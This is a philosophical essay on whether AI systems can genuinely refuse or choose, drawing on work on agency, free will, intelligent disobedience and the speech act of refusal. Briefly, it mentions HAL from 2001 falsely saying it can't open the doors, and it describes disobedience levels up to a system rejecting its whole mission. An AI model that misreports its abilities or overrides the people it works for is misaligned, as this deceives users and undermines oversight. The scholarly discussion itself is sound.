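MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, however competently, than by guessing at random. When there are two possible actions and both mistakes are equally costly, their formula reduces to

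score = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where p is how often the system takes the action that serves the goal, and ln is the natural logarithm. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system with respect to a goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its failure to get any is no accident. The measure can be adjusted to make such scores negative.

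To apply the formula to the gate, suppose that half of all visitors have a good reason, and that the goal is to open only for them. The keeper acts as the goal requires 87.5% of the time and scores 0.32. The stuck gate does so half the time and scores 0, as it should. But if we take the goal to be staying shut, the stuck gate scores 0.49, more than the keeper scored for a goal he really has. As with Dennett's lectern, a score that compares a goal only with random guessing doesn't measure whether "it is stuck" would have predicted the behaviour just as well.

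Someone therefore has to decide which goals are worth considering. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of decision is unavoidable. They start from four common conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that whether something meets each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20°. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself must change. They call the set of these choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one.

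The argument is convincing about boundaries. The iron gate alone is not an agent, but the gate and its keeper together may be. Likewise, a test for agency may give different results for an AI model and for the product built around it. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary, although they also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict. An arbitrary frame is of little use to a traveller who wants to know whether a good reason will get the gate open. That question largely settles where to draw the boundary and which changes in behaviour matter. If two travellers ask it and disagree about the answer, one of them is wrong.

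### Keepers whom no reason moves

Some keepers will fail the test, perhaps because they speak another language or didn't hear the traveller. Dennett observes that when people don't do what we expected of a rational person, we usually suppose first that they lacked some information, and only later doubt their rationality. The traveller should likewise consider whether a keeper lacked information before deciding that the gate is stuck. A keeper may also be stricter about what counts as a good reason. If he opens for only 20% of the traveller's reasons instead of 80%, two failures lower the probability that there is a keeper from 10% to about 7%, rather than to 0.5%.

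The hardest case is a keeper who has decided not to open the gate for anybody. If he opens it 5% of the time regardless of what the traveller says, perhaps to fetch firewood, the gate behaves exactly like a stuck one. Suppose the traveller initially gives this keeper and the more reasonable one a 5% probability each. After two good reasons fail, the probability of the reasonable keeper falls to 0.2%, but that of the immovable one stays at about 5%. Further reasons won't help, because they are as likely to fail with the immovable keeper as with a stuck gate. Luther's judges at Worms would have had the same problem if their only evidence had been whether he recanted. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against a refusal when the addressee may have made up its mind.

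Someone who always does the opposite of what people ask would also look unresponsive to good reasons. Dennett mentions an asylum patient like this, whose attendant manages him in a way nothing like ordinary conversation. A traveller could get past a gatekeeper like this by begging him to keep the gate shut. This would show that the gatekeeper was listening, but not that he was weighing what the traveller said.

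An immovable keeper won't respond to new reasons, but the traveller can change something else. Suppose a storm blows down part of the fence, so that a closed gate no longer keeps anyone out. On Kenton's definition, a keeper who wanted to keep people out and knew about the gap would now do something different, such as standing in it, while a stuck gate would stay as it was. A lack of response isn't conclusive, since the keeper might be asleep or might care only about the gate. But if the traveller heads for the gap and finds a man already standing there, the traveller can conclude that the obstacle is more than a stuck gate.

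## Whether a machine can choose not to comply

An adaptive lock could learn to open whenever visitors gave good reasons, however they worded them, but many people would still hesitate to say it chose to stay shut. Philosophers disagree about what more a choice requires, and a single case makes their accounts easier to compare. Suppose a landlord asks a language model for a letter telling his tenant to leave within three days, although the law gives her two months. The model replies that it won't write the letter because she might believe it and give up her home. It offers to write one with the correct date.

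Suppose too that no filter has intervened, and that the model writes lawful notices every day, so it can write this one. It declines no matter how the landlord words his request. But if he shows that the tenant received proper notice almost two months ago and has only three days left, it writes the letter. So the model seems to understand the request, and its behavior changes when the reasons change. We still need to know whether it chose to decline, and whether the reason it gave was its own.

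### Learning to pursue a goal

The least demanding accounts require only the right sort of learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the most basic difference between agents and everything else. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency and illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system comes to cause pecking because it occurs when red pellets are in view. Dretske would say that a thought now governs what the bird does.

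Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that labels images, would also count as an agent by this standard. In training, AlexNet receives a picture, assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels, and adjusts its weights when it receives the right answer. It learns to respond selectively to pandas, but it has no goal, and its outputs don't affect which picture comes next. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system must learn to produce outputs because of what they make possible later.

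Reinforcement learning can meet this requirement. In one common method, a program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a letter-writing program earns 1 point for writing a letter immediately. Asking about the notice period earns nothing at first, but leads to a better letter, which the program has already learned is worth 3 points. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for asking starts at 0, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. With practice the estimate rises towards 2.7, and the program starts to ask before it writes.

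Butlin concludes that a base model is not an agent, because its predictions during pre-training don't affect the text it sees next. The same should be true of a model that learned to decline only by copying examples of refusals. Reinforcement learning may change this, since each word a model writes becomes part of the text it continues, and the reward can depend on the whole reply. Declining the letter would then be an action if the model learned to decline through such rewards, but not if it learned by copying. Butlin accepts that training history matters this much. He denies that a program trained on examples to mimic a reinforcement-learning agent perfectly would itself be an agent, because instrumental value explains only where the mimic's training examples came from.

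This test is hard to apply to the landlord's model, which has probably had both sorts of training. The difference wouldn't matter to the landlord, because a mimic would decline the same letters and give way to the same evidence. Even a clear pass establishes little about choice. Butlin also counts a program that learned to play Atari video games as an agent, though it couldn't explain its moves.

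A single pass mark is too crude for Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, who scores systems on five dimensions instead.

| Dimension | What raises the score | The model and the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain outcomes in many different situations | It avoids misleading the tenant, however the landlord asks |
| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | It waits for a message, but has learned a great deal |
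| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | It produces only text, which the landlord would have to send |
| Planning | Learning to do things for the sake of later results | It depends on the training |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them | It states a reason, which may or may not be what moved it |

Dung holds that a system needs some goal-directedness to have any of the other dimensions of agency, so a robot that moves entirely at random is not an agent, even though it moves by itself. The low scores for autonomy and efficacy matter less for refusal. A refusal always follows a request, so acting only when prompted does not make a model less able to refuse than a person. Low efficacy need not prevent refusal either. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes,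 have diminished agency on his account, but they can still refuse treatment.

Intentionality matters most, because the working definition of refusal requires the addressee to have its own reason. Dung suggests that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. He leaves open whether weaker conditions would also be enough.

### List's three conditions

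In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), the philosopher Christian List does not take free will to require a power to break the laws of nature. He starts from the ordinary idea a judge uses when asking whether somebody signed a contract freely or was, for example, sleepwalking, drunk or acting under a compulsion. List thinks this idea amounts to three conditions, and he applies the same three to people, animals and machines. He does not claim that any current AI system meets them.

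The first is intentional agency, which means acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Like Dennett, List asks whether ascribing such states to a system explains it well. But he treats a good explanation as evidence that the states are real, not as what makes them real, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. In the landlord's case, we would look for signs that the system consistently represents the two-month rule and consistently aims not to mislead tenants. Critics reply that language models often give different users inconsistent answers and may only be reproducing statistical patterns. List answers that a system trained only to predict text could develop states that work as beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had formed representations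 of space and time that held up when the prompt was reworded.

The second condition is that the agent has alternative possibilities. List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description, so a computer could have alternatives even if its exact physical state settles what it does next. If we describe the model only as having read the landlord's request and having certain aims, many exact states of the machine fit the description. The model may write a letter in some of those states and refuse in others, so both are possible at that level.

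Having more than one possible outcome is not enough to show that a system can choose, because a roulette wheel has that too. If we know only that the wheel is spinning, it could stop at red or black, though its exact motion may settle which. List therefore counts only the possibilities that belong to our best explanation of something as an agent. When we explain why somebody voted for one party, for example, we assume that they could have voted for another. So the second condition, that the system has alternatives, depends heavily on the first, that it has aims. A person who doubts that the model has aims will also doubt that its alternatives count.

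List uses the condition to reinterpret Luther's case. He thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. A model that declines every letter of this kind could likewise have an alternative that it always rejects. It also doesn't matter if everyone can predict what the model will do. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know his reasons.

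Causal control, the third condition, is the most useful for checking a stated reason. It requires that the agent would not have acted as it did without the mental state that supposedly produced the action, and that with that state it would also have acted that way in similar circumstances. If the model declined in order to protect the tenant, it should write the letter when the tenant is in no danger of being misled, and decline when a similar lie threatens a lodger or a shopkeeper. If it declines whenever the word "tenant" comes up, it may still have declined, but its stated reason did not control the outcome.

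List does not want chess computers and thermostats to meet these conditions. A rule that takes each position to the next explains a chess computer's play just as well as saying that it considers its moves and chooses the best. He therefore ascribes free will to a system only where explaining it as a choosing agent is clearly better than the alternatives. He thinks this is warranted if the system is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible.

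Semler (2025) points out in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that if a system counts as having a mind because nobody can explain it otherwise, developers could give it one by keeping its workings obscure. People similarly explained volcanoes by the intentions of gods until they learned geology. List can reply that needing such an explanation is only evidence of a mind, and later discoveries can overturn it. He also expects greater transparency to strengthen the case for agency, because users who ask why a system did something usually want an answer in terms of aims and options. The landlord, for instance, would learn little from even a complete record of the model's internal calculations.

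### Agents without minds

Some philosophers think machines can act without having minds. List describes Luciano Floridi's view that current AI is a new form of agency without any human-like intelligence. In a 2004 paper, Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we analyse it. They allow that artificial agents may have no free will, mental states or responsibility, but argue that such agents could still "have acted differently had they chosen differently", because the agents interact with their surroundings, take in information and adapt.

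On this view the model declined to write the letter, and people can judge whether declining was the right output. It is less clear that the model refused, because refusing involves grasping a request and having a reason, and these sound like mental states. List thinks his disagreement with Floridi is partly about words, because Floridi and Sanders reserve free will for beings with special, human-like inner states and List does not. But the model wrote the letter after the landlord proved that the tenant had already received her notice, and anyone who denies that the model has beliefs needs another word for what the proof changed in it.

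Semler thinks that AI systems could have mental states in principle, but that existing ones don't. Semler grants that when ChatGPT refuses to answer a question, it may seem to want to avoid harm and to have beliefs about which answers are harmful. But Semler argues that ascribing these states to the program doesn't help explain what it does, mainly because the supposed beliefs are unstable. Small changes of wording can produce very different answers, and users can override the safety training with the right instructions. In a game of twenty questions, a language model asked to regenerate its final answer names a different object each time, whereas a person picks one object and sticks with it.

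People also behave inconsistently. Semler's example is the actress Lupita Nyong'o, who behaves very differently from one film to the next. But we know from interviews and the nature of acting that she has stable beliefs and desires behind the roles, and Semler sees no such independent evidence for ChatGPT. Semler finds it more useful to remember that the program predicts text. That explains, for instance, why researchers found language models better at decoding a message when the answer was a common phrase, and better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

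These are good reasons to doubt that a model has a belief whenever it produces a sentence. They are less relevant to a particular refusal, because a model could be unreliable at decoding messages but consistent about unlawful letters. Semler's evidence also concerns models from 2024 and earlier, and researchers can measure stability again. The landlord's case, as described, already answers part of the objection, since rewording the request did not change the model's response.

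Another of Semler's arguments concerns systems that stop learning after training. If a rule of chess changed, the program AlphaZero would keep breaking the new rule however often it lost, whereas a human player would update her beliefs. Butlin disagrees and counts such a system as an agent because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. The argument is weaker for language models, which can take in new facts during a conversation, as the landlord's model did with the earlier notice.

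### Commitments of one's own

The most direct denial that a language model can choose comes from Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, whose argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
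4. Language models lack both capacities, and therefore lack this free will.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. Somebody who sees a dog in a yard has a thought about the dog, which means something to that person. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. A wrong reading therefore makes the thermometer faulty, not mistaken in the way a person is who thinks there is a dog when there isn't. Keshet holds that a language model's sentences, like the reading, are about things only because people read them that way. On this view, the model takes on no commitment when it writes that it won't mislead the tenant, so it would not be going back on its word if it wrote the letter for another landlord an hour later. Keshet gives a similar example, in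 which a model says in one context that people ought to keep their promises, justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two.

This may well be right about responsibility, but refusal seems to require less. A two-year-old who clamps her mouth shut at the sight of broccoli has refused it, although she has made no commitment about broccoli and may eat it tomorrow. We don't blame her as we would an adult, but we still say she refused the food rather than that she was blocked from eating it. So even if Keshet's first step is true, it doesn't follow that an addressee without commitments can't refuse. Keshet could still insist that the toddler's dislike means something to her, while the model's reason means nothing to it. This part of the argument doesn't depend on responsibility.

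The accounts look less opposed if we separate three questions about the letter. I call an agent responsible if it would be appropriate to praise, blame or punish it, which is how Sripada uses the term in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*.

| Account | Is declining something the model itself does? | Would that be enough for responsibility? | Does it require consciousness? |
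|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin | Yes, if it learned this for the sake of later results | He is concerned only with minimal agency | Not among his conditions |
| Dung | To a degree, on several dimensions | No, acting on moral reasons is a further matter | Not by definition |
| List | Yes, if choosing is clearly the best explanation | No, a capacity for moral thought is needed too | No |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes | No | No |
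| Semler | Not yet, because existing models lack mental states | No, moral understanding is needed too | No |
| Keshet | No | The question doesn't arise | Left open, but its states must mean something to the model |

Semler also separates two kinds of moral agent. Both can act wrongly, but only the fuller kind can be responsible for its actions. On that view, one could say that a machine did wrong without saying it deserves blame.

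### Computed, or only computed

Opponents of machine choice often argue that a model's reply is just the result of a calculation. If this were enough to rule out choice, it would probably rule out ours too. List quotes Dennett's remark that each of us is an assemblage of trillions of cells, each "a mindless mechanism". Semler calls the mistake the redescription fallacy, a term from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony.

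A more careful opponent would object that the machine calculates with symbols that mean nothing to it. Keshet draws on John Searle, who argued that following rules for shuffling symbols is not understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything. Semler recounts Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on an underwater telegraph line between two islands. The octopus is brilliant at statistics but has never seen anything above the water. After listening long enough, it can pass for one of the islanders in ordinary conversation. But when the other islander is in danger and asks how to make a weapon from the materials at hand, the octopus can't give a convincing answer, because it doesn't know what any of the words refer to.

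This version wouldn't rule out human choice, since people have seen and handled things. The best reply comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines a being that can think and talk but has never had senses. He argues that its words could still refer to the world through the community it learned them from. Semler answers that this shows only that a thinker doesn't need senses, while the dispute is about whether a language model thinks at all. That objection is fair, but people know a notice period, unlike a spear, almost entirely through words, so a model that has only read about one is not at much of a disadvantage.

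### Drawn at random

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a separate step usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that the first word determines whether the model declines or writes the letter, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the chance of declining is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, and at T = 2 it is 75%. If developers instead have the program always take the most likely word, the model always declines.

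Keshet argues, against people who see this variety as a sign of free choice, that chance is not authorship. List would agree, since he doesn't think free will requires unpredictability. But chance doesn't exclude authorship. If it did, developers could turn a mere output into a choice by setting the program to always pick the most likely word, without changing the model's weights. An argument from chance would also cast doubt on human choices, because many processes in the brain are noisy. Libertarians about free will (philosophers who think it is incompatible with determinism) even hold that a free choice requires some openness in what happens next.

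How much chance matters depends on which part of the response it affects. If the landlord sends his request a hundred times and the model declines every time in slightly different words, chance has affected only the wording. If the model declines sixty times and writes the letter forty times, concern for the tenant doesn't explain well why it declined his first request. The concern was presumably the same the forty times it wrote the letter, so List's condition of causal control is not met. We would think much the same about a clerk who rolled a die and turned down unlawful letters only when it came up four or less.

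Repeated trials don't address Keshet's further point that a program may pick among several candidate answers by frequency or score, without recognising the one it picks as better supported. A person who weighs reasons is supposed to do more than count. But it is hard to explain what more without saying that the person's choice follows the better reasons even when the reasons change, and we can test for that in a model too.

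### Aims that somebody else put there

The model declines because its developers trained it to, but that alone does not make the refusal theirs, since people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. List calls it unrealistically strong to demand that an agent control the whole history that shaped its character, because no human could meet that demand. Butlin goes further and makes a history of training part of what an agent is.

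Developers still have more precise control over a model than parents have over a child. Parents who want honest children often fail to raise them, but developers can decide which letters a model should decline, test it on thousands of requests, and adjust its weights until it declines them. We would also doubt a person's choices if somebody had shaped them this precisely, as we do with people who have been brainwashed. Dung's account reflects part of this worry. He counts a system as less autonomous to the extent that its behaviour comes from what its designer built in, and as more autonomous if it picks up new preferences over its lifetime, as a cat does.

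However, brainwashed people trouble us largely because arguments don't change their minds. The model, by contrast, changed its answer when the landlord produced evidence, and its developers had never heard of him or his tenant. The more such cases it handles sensibly, the less of its conduct we can attribute to decisions its developers made beforehand. People also commonly refuse requests because of rules that others made. When a nightclub's owner tells the doorman to admit nobody under eighteen, the doorman is the one who refuses entry.

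### The guide dog at the kerb

Guide dogs learn to refuse unsafe commands, a skill trainers call intelligent disobedience. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog stays put. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a study of a robot that might do a guide dog's work, describes this as a critical safety skill when the dog has noticed a danger that the handler hasn't, such as a speeding car or a sudden drop.

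In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) proposes guide dogs as a pattern for AI systems that work alongside people. The five steps that Mirsky developed with Peter Stone for such systems fit the letter case fairly well. The system holds standing aims (don't help to deceive people) and works out what the requester wants now (an empty flat). It infers how the requester means to get it (by frightening the tenant with a false date) and checks this plan against the standing aims. If they conflict, it tries to resolve the conflict by proposing another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the command. The model proposed another plan when it offered a letter with the correct date.

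Mirsky also grades disobedience by how much autonomy a system has, from level 0 to level 5. A factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor is at level 0. Mirsky calls this only "perceived disobedience", and it is a clear case of being blocked. A dog that won't cross is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3 because it briefly takes control. A system that rejects its whole mission would be at level 5.

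One objection is that developers merely programmed the disobedience. Mirsky replies that the system disobeys its user, not its developers. This seems right, and it explains how one act can be both obedient and disobedient. The dog at the kerb does what its trainer taught it and refuses what its handler asks. But the reply shows only whom the dog disobeys. A gate with a time lock also blocks its user, as its designer intended, so we still have to ask whether the dog has a reason of its own to refuse.

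The dog knows the command and can walk, so it meets the first two conditions in the working definition. Its reason for staying put is harder to establish. If it freezes at the sight of a moving car because trainers rewarded it for freezing, it resembles the lock that responds to the word "doctor". If it also stops for a fallen cable or an open manhole, which it never encountered in training, and goes forward once the danger has passed, then danger explains its behavior better than any list of triggers. In that case, staying put is the dog's own action on Butlin's account, since it learned to do so for the sake of the consequences. List's conditions don't exclude the dog either, because he thinks free will is probably not confined to humans. Dung's test of reflecting on one's reasons might exclude it, but a toddler would also have trouble with that test. I would call it the dog's refusal,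 as long as the dog responds to dangers in general.

A handler at the kerb can't easily tell such a refusal from distraction because, as *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (2025) points out, a dog cannot explain in detail why it stopped. The paper proposes adding a camera system that recognises the hazard and announces it. That would help the handler, but the announcement would only identify what the camera detected, and the dog might have stopped for something else, such as dropped food. A language model can state its own reason without a second system, although that reason could likewise be wrong about its behaviour.

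*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the guide dog's problem mathematically, with the human as leader and the machine as follower. It shows that the follower can reach the goal by disobeying at the right moments if a safe path exists, and can still prevent harm if none does. The paper calls disobedience the follower's "desired and chosen behavior", but "chosen" here means that disobeying is the best move in the game. We could describe the moves of List's chess computer the same way, so the word doesn't establish whether the follower has free will.

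### When nothing is felt

List rejects an objection many people would raise, that the dog refuses and the model doesn't because the dog can be afraid. Of the four objections, this is the only one that doesn't also threaten ordinary human choice, since people do feel things. List defines free will by what a system can do, which outsiders can study, whereas consciousness is what it is like to be that system. So a being could in principle choose without feeling anything, or feel a great deal without controlling anything. Dung leaves consciousness out of his definition of agency for a practical reason: if we had to settle who is conscious first, we could never settle who is an agent. He adds that some forms of agency may still require consciousness.

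The sleepwalker, an apparent counterexample, wouldn't count as choosing on List's account, because he fails to respond to most of what people say to him and to what would normally matter to him. So his lack of consciousness needn't be the reason we don't treat what he does as chosen, though it seems to be, since he moves about and may even answer questions. Awake people often choose without noticing. A commuter who waves away the same leaflet every morning while thinking about something else has still refused it. An opponent can answer that she is at least a conscious being with interests that the leaflet doesn't serve, while nothing is in the model's interest, so it has no stake in the tenant's home or in anything else. On this view, the model's reason is a reason for somebody else.

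Companies are a useful comparison. List argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right, with aims and options that we can't reduce to those of their members. A bank can refuse a loan, and nobody supposes that the bank itself feels anything. Its staff do, as an opponent will point out, but their feelings need not have much to do with the refusal. The clerk who sent the letter may have been sorry to send it. If the bank's refusal counts only because there are people behind it who can feel, then a refusal by the landlord's model counts too, because the model has developers. But then it would be hard to say whether the refusal was the model's or theirs.

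## Saying no, and saying "I can't" instead

A bank usually refuses a loan by sending a letter, and refusing in this way is a speech act. On the working definition, a person can also refuse without saying anything. Saying no also changes what people may expect of each other, and it gives the speaker a chance to misdescribe the situation, most often by saying "I can't".

### What a "no" prevents

Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, begins by contrasting refusing with persuading. A patient can refuse to release her health records just by saying "I hereby refuse", but nobody can persuade anyone by saying "I hereby persuade you". Persuading someone depends on what they end up believing. Refusing doesn't depend on the outcome in this way, so if the hospital releases the records anyway, the patient has still refused.

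Caponetto calls a refusal a "second-turn" act because it has to answer something, such as a request, an offer or an invitation. Suppose Ana asks Tom to drive her to the airport. Her request does not oblige him to drive her, but he will be obliged if he says yes. On Caponetto's account, his "no" stops that obligation from taking effect. It also commits him to not driving her, and Ana can tell from it that she should book a taxi.

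Orders work differently. In one of Caponetto's examples, a general commands a private to fetch wood, and the private replies, "No, I won't do that." The command already obliges her to go, whatever she says, so Caponetto describes her reply as an announcement of disobedience. In another example, Giulia starts giving her friend Lucy orders on a camping trip, and Lucy gives the same reply. Giulia has no authority over Lucy unless Lucy lets the order pass. Lucy is objecting to being bossed about, and her objection makes the order fail.

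By this standard, the neighbour who answers "No, I still need it" when asked to return a borrowed ladder isn't performing an act of refusal either, because she was already obliged to return it. Most people would say she refused. Caponetto accepts that ordinary usage is looser and says the choice of word matters little. Her distinction is still useful, because it shows that a speaker can use the same "no" to prevent an obligation, defy one or deny that there ever was one.

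A speaker also needs the standing to refuse. If someone offers you a coffee and a stranger turns it down for you, the stranger's refusal has no effect. For most requests, the person asked has this standing, as does anyone they allow to reply for them. Refusing a request for permission also requires authority over the matter. If Matt asks Clare whether he can borrow Anna's laptop, Clare has no authority to say yes or no.

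The philosopher Elinor Mason thinks that refusing always takes authority of this kind. She imagines Brian, who is under house arrest and turns down an invitation to a party. He has no authority to accept, so in her view his refusal is defective too. Caponetto replies that accepting an invitation requires being able to go, but declining requires only being able to stay away. Brian can therefore say "Sorry, I can't" and decline perfectly well.

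If Caponetto is right, a person can perform the speech act of refusing even when they could not have complied. The table shows how this differs from refusing as the working definition describes it.

| Tom's reply to Ana | Has he performed the speech act? | Has he refused on the working definition? |
|---|---|---|
| He could drive her and says "No, sorry" | Yes | Yes |
| He could drive her but says his car has broken down | Yes | Yes, and he has lied |
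| His car really has broken down and he says "Sorry, I can't" | Yes | No, the request was blocked |
| He could drive her, reads the message and ignores it | Usually not | Yes |

### A "no" that goes unrecognised

Suppose Tom does say no, but Ana takes it as a joke and waits for him at her door. Some philosophers would say that he only tried to refuse. Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby made the best-known argument for this view in their work on sex and pornography. They hold that a speech act such as refusing needs uptake, meaning that the hearer recognises what the speaker is trying to do. Langton borrows an example of an actor who sees a real fire in the theatre and shouts a warning, which the audience takes for part of the play. Similarly, if a man has learned to hear a woman's "no" as part of a game, she can say it and still fail to refuse. Langton and Hornsby call this silencing, and Langton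 argued in 1993 that pornography can help cause it.

Daniel Jacobson objected that, on this view, the man in the example was not refused, which seems to make it harder to say that he raped her. Hornsby and Langton answered that failing to refuse is not the same as consenting, and that sex without consent is rape whether or not anyone managed to refuse it. This answers the objection, but many people will still want to say that the woman refused and the man failed to understand her. Alexander Bird defended something close to this by denying that refusing needs uptake.

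Mary Kate McGowan proposed that silencing can also happen when the man understands that the woman is trying to refuse but doesn't accept that she has the authority. Caponetto rejected this explanation in *On silencing, authority, and the act of refusal* (2017). If a sexual advance is a request for permission, as McGowan's account implies, a man who makes one has already acknowledged the woman's authority over her own body. Caponetto also objects that the account treats female sexuality as an object. She suggests instead that some men intend their advances as orders, which don't allow for refusal.

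The working definition requires nothing of the hearer, and this seems to be an advantage. It counts the woman as having refused even if the man never recognises her refusal. A neighbour whose "no" never reaches the person who asked was still unwilling. Uptake matters more for what happens afterwards. Ana can't fairly complain that Tom left her without a taxi if she knew he had said no.

### When silence is an answer

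In 1862, an English court had to decide whether silence could count as accepting an offer to buy a horse. Paul Felthouse had offered his nephew £30 15s. for the horse and written that he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew wanted to sell and told an auctioneer, Bindley, to keep the horse out of a sale, but he never replied to his uncle. Bindley sold the horse by mistake. Felthouse sued Bindley and lost, because the nephew had never told his uncle that he accepted.

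So Felthouse could not turn silence into a yes by announcing that he would treat it as one. It is easier to treat silence as a no. If Ana writes, "Tell me by Friday if you can drive me", and hears nothing, she can reasonably ask someone else. Caponetto's account helps explain the difference. Accepting creates an obligation, which it would be unfair to impose on someone for keeping quiet. Refusing leaves the person asked without that obligation, and so does silence.

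Ana may be entitled to treat Tom's silence as a no even if his phone was broken and he never saw the message, but in that case he has not refused. For his silence to be a speech act, he would have to know about her request and mean her to take his silence as an answer. A guest who responds with a long stare when the host asks for an apology has given such an answer. If Tom reads the message but hopes Ana thinks it went astray, he is withholding the lift and hiding that he is doing so.

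When the usual answer is yes, silence counts as a yes. Caponetto discusses a New Year's Eve crowd in Scotland, where people link hands to sing Auld Lang Syne without asking one another. Anyone who joins in and says nothing has accepted, and a man who doesn't want his hands held has to pull them away. In another example, an intern fetches his boss's coffee every morning at her request. One day he says "No" as soon as he sees her. Caponetto says that he is answering a request she no longer needs to repeat because it has become a habit.

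### Opting out

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the British philosopher H. P. Grice argued that people normally expect each other's contributions to suit the purpose of the conversation. A speaker can quietly break this expectation, for instance by leaving out something the hearer needs, and may well mislead the hearer. Or the speaker can opt out by making it plain that he is unwilling to cooperate, as in Grice's example, "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed."

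Someone who says "my lips are sealed" can still speak. He means that he won't say more, perhaps because of a promise, and he expects the hearer to understand this. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut asks the ship's computer, HAL, to open the doors and let him in. HAL says it is afraid it can't do that, though it controls the doors, and soon explains that the mission is too important for the astronaut to jeopardise.

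People say "can't" in this way partly out of politeness. "I can't come to your party" sounds less like a judgement on the party than "I don't want to come". It usually deceives nobody, because both people know "can't" may mean either "unable" or "unwilling". But it causes trouble when the hearer takes it literally and tries to help. If Tom falsely tells Ana he can't drive her because his car is in the garage, she may offer him hers. He must then admit he doesn't want to go or think of another obstacle. His made-up reason gives Ana a false problem to solve, while a vague "can't" would have let her consider that he might be unwilling.

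### Whose words are they?

Suppose the language model in the landlord's case had replied only "I can't help with that." The wording looks like a refusal, but the reply could be the model's own speech act, the company's, or nobody's.

Recent work by Butlin and the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn on whether AI systems can make assertions gives reasons to doubt that "I can't" is the model's own assertion. They set two requirements for assertion. The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, as we do when we stop trusting a liar. They think base models fail the first requirement, and that models further trained for accuracy may meet it but still fail the second.

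A refusal isn't an assertion, but a similar worry applies. If Tom says no to a party and then turns up, the host can complain that he went back on his word. But a landlord who got his letter on the second attempt probably wouldn't complain that the model had broken a commitment not to write it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave, gives a model's earlier messages the lowest rank in its hierarchy of instructions, "No Authority". An earlier "no" is therefore not an instruction to refuse again, although the rule behind it may be.

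People often write to chatbots in the imperative, but the same hierarchy suggests that a model can refuse some of these instructions without disobeying. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions outrank those of users. An instruction that conflicts with a higher one does not apply. In Caponetto's terms, a user who gives such an instruction is more like Giulia at the campsite than like the general, because the model was never obliged to follow it.

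Many of these replies can reasonably be treated as the company's. Caponetto allows a person to reply through somebody else, and a company that puts a chatbot on its help page has arranged for the program to reply on its behalf. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a complaint from Jake Moffatt, who had been misinformed by Air Canada's chatbot about fares for bereaved passengers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the information on its website. It would be equally strange for an airline to say that its chatbot, and not the airline, had refused a refund.

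A company can be answerable for what its model says without meaning it, though. If a model declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, the company that developed it would probably call this a mistake. The company may owe the user an apology, but it never decided to withhold that information. Its role is smaller still when people download the model and run it on their own machines. OpenAI also lets developers insert messages into a conversation under the model's name, so a record can contain a refusal that the model didn't write.

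The third answer is that no one performs a speech act when the system produces the sentence. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce apologies because they echo what people say, and that there are reasons to think they aren't the kind of agents that can apologise. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) similarly warn that people tend to find meaning and intent in a model's output where there is none.

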